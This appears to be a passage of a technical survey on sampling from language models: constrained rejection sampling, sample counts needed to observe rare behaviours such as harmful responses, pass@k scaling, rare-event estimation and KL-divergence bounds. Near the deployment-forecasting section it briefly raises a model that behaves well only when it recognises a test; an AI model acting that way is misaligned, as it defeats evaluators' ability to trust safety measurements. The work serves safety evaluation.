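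Parys and colleagues illustrate the gain from CARS with the invalid expression "0++". The model puts probability 0.30 on invalid first tokens and 0.45 on "0". After "0", it writes an invalid token with probability 0.55 and "+" with probability 0.45. After "0+", it writes a second "+" with probability 0.45. Older adaptive rejection sampling excludes only the failed prefix, "0++", which removes 0.45³ ≈ 0.09 of the probability. CARS also excludes the invalid alternatives at the earlier steps, which removes 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.64. After this one failure, the older method multiplies the original acceptance rate by 1.1, and CARS multiplies it by 2.8.

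Goc and Flamich's lower bound of C∞ draws, here 1/Z, does not apply to CARS because the bound assumes that every draw comes from the base model. CARS changes the distribution between draws, using next-token probabilities and checks on unfinished text.

The table shows how many generations Meta's Llama 3.1 8B needed to produce 100 valid outputs. In the first three tasks, the model wrote test files for software, with a limit of 2,000 generations and no grammar in the prompt. In the others, it generated molecules of a specified class.

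| Task | Plain rejection | Excluding failed prefixes | Excluding invalid first tokens | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 601 | 130 |
| XML files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 893 | 440 |
| SQL test scripts | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,004 |
| Acrylates | 2,100 (extrapolated) | 871 | 2,100 (extrapolated) | 277 |
| Chain extenders | 105 | 106 | 106 | 108 |
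| Isocyanates | 139 | 132 | 154 | 132 |

Averaged over the three molecule classes, CARS needed 4.3 times fewer samples than plain rejection, but the reduction comes almost entirely from acrylates. In the other two classes, plain rejection already needed only 105 and 139 generations, so CARS had little room to improve on it.

On 1,034 questions that the model had to translate into database queries, CARS used 1,146 generations and plain rejection used 2,126. Masking needed one generation per question, but only 52.5% of its queries gave the right result, compared with 57.8% for CARS. Maintaining the tree took about 4% of the running time across all tasks. Memory use varied widely, with a median of 431 megabytes and a maximum of 285 gigabytes. A user can stop adding to the tree at any point and still get exact samples.

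Exact sampling requires the final accept-or-reject decision on unmasked draws. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an earlier method, ASAp, that also subtracts the probability of known invalid prefixes. Parys and colleagues explain that ASAp still generates each sample by masking, so its output approaches π* only in the limit and can be badly skewed for thousands of samples.

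The same idea works for a single token. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, draw a token, check it, and if it is invalid, remove it and draw again. If valid tokens have a combined probability of 0.001 and one invalid token has the other 0.999, plain rejection needs 1,000 checks on average and the adaptive version about two. The number of checks depends mainly on how many invalid tokens are individually about as likely as all the valid ones together. On a pattern-matching task, the adaptive version made generation about 50 times faster than checking the whole vocabulary. It needs fewer checks, but the resulting text has the same bias as with masking unless a particle method corrects it.

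### When an early check is possible

Pruning works well when failures share short prefixes. In a program-synthesis task that Parys and colleagues examine, Llama assigned a 27.7% probability to starting with "(set", a command that appears in the prompt but cannot begin a solution. One check at the first position ruled out all but one of the 128,256 possible tokens. On two sets of such problems, the older adaptive method needed 16 and 4.5 times as many model calls as CARS.

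Pruning works badly when a violation appears only late in the text. If the constraint requires a particular token at position 20, a draw can fail only after 19 unrestricted tokens, and excluding that prefix removes almost no probability. Parys and colleagues ran into this problem when they required SQL test files to contain a timeout directive that the model hardly ever wrote. In 2,000 attempts, plain rejection accepted nothing, and CARS accepted fewer than 0.1% of its draws. Pruning doesn't help with GUARD's "amazing" task either, because a text without the word can still comply until its last few tokens, but a trained proposal does help.

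For some constraints, violations may appear early, but no exact check exists for unfinished text. A compiler, for example, checks whole programs. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses a larger language model to write short Python functions that recognise a smaller model's typical mistakes, then uses these functions as the checker in CARS. When writing code for the compiler framework MLIR, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 often used operators that do not exist. A filter for three of these operators caught 35% of the model's errors.

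In one TypeScript experiment, three rounds of such filters raised the share of programs that compiled from 16% to 70%. The samples are no longer exact, since a filter can miss errors and block valid programs that the model rarely writes. The number of extra tokens depended on where the errors occurred and how common they were. On average, each sample used 60.5% more tokens for MLIR and 26.5% more for summaries that must not leak private data. On TypeScript, the smallest Qwen model made so many mistakes that it used about ten times as many tokens per sample. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer mistakes but still used five times as many tokens, because it often added an explanation after the code, and the filter could reject the response only once the model had written the whole program.

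## How many samples it takes to see a rare behaviour

Developers often want to know only whether a model ever does something, such as reveal private data or solve a given problem, or how often it does so. A single occurrence shows that the model can do it, and need not be a faithful sample from any target distribution. The tester needs only a way to recognise the behaviour, not an acceptance rule or a bound on the likelihood ratio.

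Suppose each response to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. As with a hard constraint, the first occurrence then takes 1/p draws on average, or e^KL. A tester who stops after 1/p draws has a 37% chance of seeing nothing. In general, n draws all miss with probability

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn),

so log(1/δ)/p draws are enough to see the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − δ. For p = 0.00001, this comes to 69,000 draws for an even chance, 300,000 for 95% and 461,000 for 99%.

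Estimating p takes more draws than detecting the behaviour. The number of occurrences in n draws has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p draws. Ten occurrences in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

### What zero occurrences imply

If n draws show no occurrence, p may be zero or merely small, but it is unlikely to be large. The probability of n misses is 5% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

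p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ log(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a behaviour never appears in n samples, the 95% upper limit on its probability p is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 samples. Whatever the true p is, the limit falls below it in at most 5% of such tests. This does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how plausible each value of p was beforehand. Seeing no instances also gives almost no information about which of two probabilities far below the limit is correct. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

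Test responses that never show a behaviour place an upper limit on its probability, but that limit is often too high to be reassuring. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported volume of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10^−6 would occur 2,500 times a day, and a million test responses without it would still allow up to 7,500 occurrences a day at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a behaviour will occur less than once on average in a given number of uses, a tester needs three times that number of responses, all without the behaviour.

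Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a single response can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they first generated one response by choosing the most probable token at each step, then drew 10,000 random responses. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response.

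| Model | One response | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from the switch to random sampling, and part from errors by the automatic judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then even with a perfectly safe model, 63% of requests would have at least one response flagged as harmful after 10,000 draws. Measuring a rarer behaviour therefore requires a judge with a lower false-positive rate.

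### Why an average over prompts misleads

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 responses per problem in mathematics and programming. They counted the share of problems with at least one correct response in k attempts, a measure known as pass@k. For Gemma-2B on programming-contest problems, it rose from 0.02% at one attempt to 7.1% at 10,000. Many of their curves roughly followed

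−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

which is a power law. Once most problems have a correct response, the left-hand side is close to the share that still have none. The fit was not universal, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct departed from it clearly on formal mathematics. Models of the Pythia family solved no programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts each, which by the 3/n rule still allows a success probability of 0.03% on any one of them.

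The power law is puzzling because the failure rate on a single prompt, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trace the power law to variation in p between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001, for an average of about 0.05. The table gives the probability that k tries on the same prompt all fail.

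| k | p = 0.1 | p = 0.0001 | Average of the two groups | If every prompt had the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.999 | 0.674 | 0.598 |
| 100 | <0.001 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | <0.001 | 0.905 | 0.452 | <0.001 |
| 10,000 | <0.001 | 0.368 | 0.184 | <0.001 |

If half the prompts take 10 draws on average to show the behaviour and the other half take 10,000, the average wait across prompts is 5,005 draws. Calculating the wait from the average p gives only about 20 draws, which is the average wait when the tester picks a new prompt at random for every draw. The average p is therefore enough to predict when a behaviour will first appear in varied use, but not how many prompts will still look safe after k tries each.

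Two groups produce a plateau followed by an exponential fall. A power law needs a whole range of probabilities reaching down towards zero. After k tries, most of the prompts without an occurrence have p below roughly 1/k, so the failure rate depends on how many such prompts there are. If the density of p near zero is C·p^(b−1), the average failure rate at large k is approximately

∫ e^(−pk)·C·p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

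where Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this shape near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve the failure rate. On a single prompt, ten times as many tries raise the failure rate to the tenth power, which turns 0.5 into 0.001.

In data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the failure rate on each prompt fell exponentially with the number of samples. For one model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the average failure rate on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. Every request had produced a harmful response within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of near-zero probabilities to slow the decline. For any finite set of prompts, the average failure rate must eventually fall faster than a power law, or level off if the behaviour is impossible on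 some of them.

### Predicting the curve beyond the data

With b draws per prompt, a tester can estimate pass@k directly for any k up to b by calculating the fraction of possible sets of k draws that contain a success. For larger k, the tester must extrapolate, usually by plotting −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that such lines often predicted success rates above 100%. The fitted points come from the same draws and have unequal errors, both of which violate the assumptions of ordinary regression.

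More data at small k may not help, because the power law that matters at large k can be invisible there. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.00025 at k = 10,000. The true rate is 0.008, about 30 times higher.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model the distribution of p across prompts. They assume that it is a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, and choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most likely. They then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to get the prediction. The fit uses the counts themselves, so a prompt with no successes in 20 draws is not assumed to have p = 0. They give each new draw to a prompt with the fewest successes so far,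 because easy prompts provide little information about large k.

On three datasets, this method predicted pass@k more accurately than the alternatives, including the estimator of Schaeffer and colleagues, which also fits a distribution but consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The comparison used 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, so it could not check success probabilities below about 10^−4. Extra samples cannot correct the prediction if the true distribution is not a beta distribution.

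### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Other methods try to estimate very small probabilities without waiting for the event to occur by chance. Wu and Hilton tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using prompts of randomly chosen tokens. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token if it always chose the most probable next token. They used 4.3 billion prompts to find tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, then allowed each method 65,536 model calls to estimate those probabilities.

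The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They drew prompts from a proposal distribution in which the event was more common, then weighted each occurrence by the prompt's original probability divided by its probability under the proposal, which makes the estimate correct on average. Importance sampling still has to find occurrences, which is infeasible for some events. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, finding an input that produces a given output would be infeasible, even though the output's probability would be easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

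Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The best of these methods splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial samples. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than direct sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and that recombining activations tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their method divides the event into stages. For instance, a probability of 10^−9 is the product of nine stage probabilities of 0.1. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to the event, copies them and varies the copies at random. It was more accurate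 than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

For complete responses to a fixed prompt, Angell and colleagues sample from a proposal q, which is a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. They weight each harmful response y by π_ref(y)/q(y). The number of draws needed is again roughly e^KL, where KL is now the divergence from q to the distribution of harmful responses. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^−4.

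Across 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, the probability of harm often varied by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. For one request to Phi-4, the probability ranged from about 0.000001 to 0.19.

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues needs no proposal distribution. It extends many responses in parallel, periodically sorts them into groups, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Copies share the weight of their group, so the estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it very noisy. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with probability 0.0000124. Grouping first by internal activations and later by toxicity score was as effective as direct sampling with 2.16 times as many draws. The equivalent figure was only 0.38 for grouping by score alone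 and 0.18 for random grouping.

By the same calculation, each response from the method of Angell and colleagues was worth about 0.6 direct draws in this test, so the method's tenfold saving does not carry over to every model and event. Even with the best grouping, the estimate from a single run of 14,336 responses had a standard deviation of 0.00002, larger than the probability being estimated. The reference value for that probability is also rough, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million draws.

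Draws from a proposal aimed at one event can give poor estimates if the event is later defined more broadly. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on another prompt, which made the event nearly seven times as common. Reused draws from two proposal-based methods then underestimated its probability by about 60%, while reused weighted ensemble draws were within 3% when the early groups were based on internal activations.

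In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They use exponentially tilted distributions as proposals, with a readability index in place of the reward. To sample from these distributions, they repeatedly keep the start of a story, regenerate the rest and accept or reject the change. They then combine samples from several strengths of tilt to calculate the estimate.

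### From a test set to deployment

A deployed model receives far more queries than any test contains, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000. They convert each query's p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is nearly a straight line at the top end. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that one query in n exceeds. In terms of p, the forecast is

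−log p_n = A·n^(−c),

where p_n is the probability that one query in n exceeds, and A and c come from the fitted line. Suppose −log p_n is 10 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 1,000, so p_n rises from 0.00005 to 0.0003. Each further factor of ten in n multiplies −log p_n by 0.8. At 100,000 queries it is 5.12, and the forecast for p_n is 0.006.

The main experiments used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Usually, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

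| Forecast | Top-ten line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a smaller experiment that estimated p by sampling 100 to 500 responses per query, the average error was only 0.17.

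The third forecast matters because many small probabilities can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.003% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 95%.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast for their paraphrased requests, using 30% of them to predict the highest p among the rest. The prediction was close, but the test was fairly easy because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split can put paraphrases of the same request in both.

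Forecasts of this kind fail when the most dangerous queries are of a type missing from the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 produces the behaviour half the time, through a mechanism that ordinary queries never activate. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case its ten highest scores contain no information about them. A deployment with 500,000 queries would include about ten. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so extrapolation from a thousand queries to billions remains untested.

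They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Users who reword a request after a refusal violate this assumption. Kazdan and colleagues' method requires independent attempts, so it does not apply to a coding agent that revises its program after reading an error message.

Forecasts based on recognisable test queries would be unreliable for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. That probability could be far below 10^−9, the lowest their experiments went, and those experiments covered only single-token outputs from models of at most four layers.

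## How many samples an approximate sampler needs

Exact rejection sampling takes at least C∞ draws on average, even if the responses with the largest ratios make up a tiny share of the target. Block and Polyanskiy study approximate samplers, which take n independent draws from the base model and may use any rule to pick one. They ask how large n must be for the chosen response's distribution to be within total variation distance ε of the target. At ε = 0.05, no event's probability is off by more than five percentage points.

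### Truncating the likelihood ratio

Block and Polyanskiy's sampler is a small change to von Neumann's:

1. Choose a threshold M and remove from the target every response with w > M.
2. Run ordinary rejection sampling for the rest of the target, using n draws.
3. Return an accepted draw, or an arbitrary one if the sampler accepts none.

The first step introduces an error of exactly P_*(w > M), the probability that a response from the target has a ratio above M. Rescaling the rest of the target raises its largest ratio to at most M/(1 − P_*(w > M)), so the chance of accepting nothing is at most exp(−n·(1 − P_*(w > M))/M). Allowing ε/2 for each error gives

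n = M·log(2/ε)/(1 − ε/2), where M satisfies P_*(w > M) ≤ ε/2.

Huang and colleagues adapt this argument to language models as a step toward bounding lost reward. They cap the ratio w at M instead of removing the responses above it. Capping loses only the excess over M, which is the average of max(0, 1 − M/w) under the target.

When the distribution of w is unknown, we can choose M using a divergence such as χ². The average of w under the target is C = 1 + χ², so by Markov's inequality P_*(w > M) is at most C/M. Setting M = 2C/ε is enough, since it keeps this probability at or below ε/2. For targets far from the base model, the number of draws is then of order χ²/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

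KL takes slightly more work because log w can be negative, and Markov's inequality needs a non-negative quantity. The average of 1/w under the target is at most 1, so the average of log w − 1 + 1/w is at most the KL divergence. This expression is never negative, and it exceeds log M − 1 whenever w > M. Therefore

P_*(w > M) ≤ KL/(log M − 1),

and M = e·exp(2·KL/ε) keeps the lost probability below ε/2. Block and Polyanskiy's general theorem, which covers many divergences at once, has a 4 in place of the 2. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, reduce it to about 1 with a sampler from data compression, provided that the user knows the KL divergence. In every version the number of draws is exponential in KL/ε, so halving the permitted error squares the exponential factor.

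### What no selection rule can avoid

A cleverer way of choosing among the n draws would save very little. A rule can return a response y only if y is among the draws, which happens with probability at most n·π_ref(y). The output's likelihood ratio therefore never exceeds n, and every response with w > n appears too rarely. Adding up the shortfalls gives

total variation distance ≥ E_*[max(0, 1 − n/w)].

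This is the capping error above with n in place of M. Capped rejection sampling is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rule for any target.

To show that the divergence bounds are also nearly tight, Block and Polyanskiy construct a bad case. An event has probability ε/n under the base model and 2ε under the target, and the odds between responses are otherwise unchanged. With n draws, a rule returns the event with probability at most ε, so it misses the target by at least ε. The KL divergence of this pair is at most 2ε·log(2n), and its χ² divergence is at most 4εn. Solving for n shows that some targets need at least

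½·exp(KL/(2ε)) draws, and some need at least χ²/(4ε).

If the event's target probability is only slightly above ε, instead of 2ε, the exponent in the KL bound rises to almost KL/ε, so the constant that Flamich and Wells obtain cannot be improved.

The bad case is a different target for each number of draws n, so it doesn't show whether a single target can stay difficult as n grows. Block and Polyanskiy construct a single target for which the error falls only slightly faster than 1/log n. Reducing the error on such a target from 0.1 to 0.05 requires roughly squaring the number of draws.

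### The same KL divergence at very different costs

Consider a target that behaves like the base model 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it returns a response from a set A that the base model produces once in a million draws. The likelihood ratio is about 100,000 on A and 0.9 elsewhere, so

KL = 0.1·log(100,000) + 0.9·log(0.9) ≈ 1.151 − 0.095 = 1.06 nats.

A sampler needs at least 50,000 draws to come within 0.05 of the target, even though the exponential of the KL divergence is only 2.9. To be that close, it must return a response from A at least 5% of the time, and it can only return a response it has drawn. The probability that n draws include a response from A is at most n/1,000,000, which is below 5% when n is less than 50,000.

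The exact minimum is about 51,300 samples, achieved by returning a response from A if the batch contains one and any draw otherwise. The same rule achieves the minimum for other permitted errors.

| Permitted error | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 10,050 |
| 0.05 | 51,300 |
| 0.01 | 94,300 |
| 0 | 105,400 |

At a permitted error of 0.10, the sampler can ignore A. As the permitted error falls below 0.10, the number of draws needed rises almost immediately to tens of thousands.

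A yes-or-no requirement that the base model satisfies 34.8% of the time also has a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, but eight draws bring a sampler within 0.05 of the target. The requirement raises the probability of every acceptable response by the same factor of 2.9, while the other target leaves most probabilities nearly unchanged and raises a few by a factor of 100,000. In general, if a share a of the target has a ratio R of target to base probability, it contributes about a·log R to the KL divergence. For a given KL divergence, a small share can therefore have a ratio as large as exp(KL/a), which is why KL is divided by ε in exp(KL/ε).

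### The exp(KL) threshold for importance sampling

The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis seems to contradict this, since it puts the required number of draws near e^KL. It concerns importance sampling, where the average of w·f over n base-model draws estimates the target average of a function f. The theorem has two halves, with t ≥ 0 in both:

- If n = exp(KL + t), the expected error is at most ‖f‖·(e^(−t/4) + 2·√P_*(log w > KL + t/2)), where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the target.
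- If n = exp(KL − t), the estimate for the constant function f = 1 reaches 1 − δ with probability at most e^(−t/2) + P_*(log w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

For f = 1, the estimate is the average weight, which should be 1. With too few draws, it is usually below 1 because the batch contains none of the heavily weighted responses that hold most of the target's probability.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also consider the case where the weights are known only up to the constant Z and the user rescales them to sum to 1. With exp(KL − t) draws, the chance that the batch contains any response with log w above KL − t/2 is at most e^(−t/2). Without such a response, the rescaled weights describe only the part of the target with low ratios, and the user can't detect this from their sum because it is always 1.

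Both halves contain the probability that log w is far from its mean, the KL divergence. The threshold is sharp only if this probability is small, as it often is when log w is a sum of many small contributions. As an example, the table applies the earlier shift from an even choice between two tokens to a 66-to-34 one independently at every position. Logarithms are in nats, and the 5% column uses a normal approximation.

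| Tokens | KL | Standard deviation of log w | log w exceeded by 5% of the target | log C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| 2,000 | 104 | 14.1 | 127 | 195 |
| 20,000 | 1,042 | 44.4 | 1,115 | 1,950 |

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the length, more slowly than the KL divergence. At 20,000 tokens, the theorem with t = 400 bounds the error at 0.4% of ‖f‖. With the same t below the threshold, the average weight has less than one chance in 100,000 of reaching one half. The change from failure to success is therefore fairly abrupt on the scale of log n.

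At 200 tokens the concentration is much weaker. Five per cent of the target has ratios above e^17.7, or about 50 million, whereas e^KL is about 33,500. For an exponentially tilted target, the standard deviation of log w is the standard deviation of the reward under the target, divided by β. Users who can estimate this can judge whether e^KL is a reasonable guide.

In the example with the one-in-a-million set, log w is −0.1 for 90% of the target's probability and 11.5 for the other 10%. Its mean, 1.06, is close to neither value. The probability in the first half of the theorem stays at 0.1 until t reaches 20.9, so the error bound remains above 0.63·‖f‖ until n is about 3.5 billion. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that three draws are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold applies to targets whose log ratios cluster around the mean, while Block and Polyanskiy's exp(KL/ε) is large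 enough even for the worst target with a given KL divergence.

### Rare events and the exact condition

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar theorem for estimating the probability P of a rare event to within a small relative error, where the target is the original distribution conditioned on the event. *Beyond exponential tilting*, from October 2026, works out how sharp this threshold is for events caused by random Gaussian noise. It uses Cantelli's inequality to show that, under the target, log w exceeds its mean by s or more with probability at most V/(V + s²), where V is the variance of log w, so a small variance means a sharp threshold.

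With direct sampling, all the ratios are equal, as with a hard constraint, so V is zero and the threshold is exactly 1/P draws. As the noise level falls and the event becomes rarer, 1/P grows exponentially in one over the noise level. If the noise is instead shifted to centre on the most likely way for the event to happen, the threshold grows only as one over the square root of the noise level. The variance of log w then approaches a constant, so the uncertainty around the threshold is a fixed factor, however rare the event.

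That factor can still be enormous. With V = 1, Cantelli's inequality needs s ≈ 10 to bring the probability down to 1%, and the theorem then guarantees accuracy only at about 440 million times the threshold. The actual distribution is far more favourable. If the boundary of the event is flat, log w is at most 1 nat above its mean in the limit of small noise, so the largest ratio is 2.7 times e^KL. The variance doesn't capture this because it counts deviations in both directions, while only large ratios require more samples.

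*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces these bounds with an exact condition. The condition applies to a sequence of problems that may become steadily harder, where n can change from one problem to the next. The ratio of the importance sampling estimate to the true value converges to 1 if and only if w/n tends to zero in probability under the target, which means n must eventually be far larger than the ratio w for almost all responses from the target. A condition based on KL requires only that n be large compared with the exponential of the average log ratio.

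For the two-option tokens, log w is approximately normal, so half the target has ratios above e^KL. If n is e^KL times the exponential of two standard deviations of log w, about 2% of the target still has ratios above n, at any length. The estimate converges only if log n exceeds the KL divergence by a number of standard deviations that grows without limit. Beh and colleagues also prove that n is large enough, even if log w does not concentrate, when log n grows faster than the KL divergence. This requires many more than e^KL draws, which is consistent with the exp(KL/ε) bound for approximate sampling.

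### The tail profile

All these results involve P_*(w ≥ M) as a function of M. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, call this function coverage. They show that if it falls to ε at M, then M·log(1/ε) draws are necessary and sufficient for an approximate sample, up to logarithmic factors. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the same function to compare a trained model with the distribution of its data, and describes KL as the mean of the log ratio and this function as the log ratio's full distribution.

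The lower bound for selection rules shows why the profile predicts how many samples are needed. With n draws, any response with w ≥ 2n is returned with at most half its probability under P_*, so the error is at least ½·P_*(w ≥ 2n). For the one-in-a-million set, the profile is 0.1 for every M from just above 0.9 up to 100,000, and then drops to zero. The bound therefore gives an error of at least 0.05 for any n up to 50,000, which is very close to the true minimum at n = 50,000.

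The profile also applies to targets whose ratio w has no maximum, such as the earlier case of normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.5. Under that target, log w is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so w exceeds 198 with probability 5%. Capping the ratio at 188 introduces an error of 0.025 in total variation distance, and 710 draws reduce the chance of accepting none to 0.025, so the total error is at most 0.05. No rule can achieve an error of 0.05 with fewer than about 97 draws. The table compares the possible predictions for all three targets at ε = 0.05.

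| Target | e^KL | χ²/ε | exp(KL/ε) | M where the tail falls to 0.05 or less | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement met 34.8% of the time | 2.9 | 38 | 1.5 billion | 2.9 | 8 |
| 10% on a one-in-a-million set | 2.9 | 200,000 | 1.5 billion | 100,000 | 51,300 |
| Normal rewards, β = 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,070 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 198 | 97 to 710 |

The χ² prediction is within a factor of about eleven in each row, but it is much less accurate for long responses. For the two-option target at 20,000 tokens, log C is 1,950, while 95% of the target has log w below 1,115. Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise argue that a sample size based on the variance of the weights is larger than necessary. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) concludes the opposite, that χ² gives the sharper requirement when it is finite. The two conclusions concern different tasks. Sanz-Alonso's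 condition includes accurately estimating the average of w, which depends heavily on the largest ratios, whereas a missed response affects total variation distance only in proportion to its probability.

Estimating Z is also harder than producing a sample. For a requirement that the base model satisfies with probability Z, about 4.6/Z draws bring a sampler within 0.01 of the target. Estimating Z to within 1% takes about 10,000/Z draws, the same as estimating the probability of any other rare behaviour. Block and Shetty prove that this gap holds in general. Their condition for estimating Z involves the area under the coverage curve, and the number of draws must grow at least as fast as 1/ε². A sampler that knows a suitable cap on exp(r/β) does not need Z, so it can avoid these extra draws.

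A suitable cap is hard to find in practice. A batch of draws gives an estimate of the profile (the share of the total weight from draws with ratios above M), but no information about responses that have not yet appeared. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common check, which stops sampling once the estimated variance is small, can be passed after a number of draws that does not depend on the target. They propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and accepting a sample size of n when this average is below a threshold such as 0.01.

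Their check detects many failures, but they also describe a target that it misses. The base model gives N responses equal probability, while the target gives one of them about half its probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. When N is a million, e^KL is about 500, yet importance sampling needs far more than a million draws. With 10,000 draws, 99% of batches miss the favoured response. All the weights in such a batch are equal, so the largest share is 0.0001, the lowest possible, and the check finds no problem.

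## The KL divergence that best-of-n selection can reach

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws n in advance. The KL divergence of its output distribution from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, for any base model and reward function.

### The distribution of the winning response

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it is easiest to describe with percentiles. Let u be the share of the base model's output that scores below a given response. If rewards vary continuously and never tie, the percentile of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a percentile below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winning percentile,

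n·u^(n−1).

The base model's density is 1 everywhere, so this is also the likelihood ratio w. With n = 16, the ratio is 16 at the very top, 1 at the 83rd percentile and about 0.0005 at the median. Averaging log w over winning responses gives the KL divergence:

KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n when u has this density. For all but the smallest n, the result is close to log n − 1. (Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use the same density to find when best-of-n matches the exponentially tilted distribution exactly.)

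### From equality to upper bound

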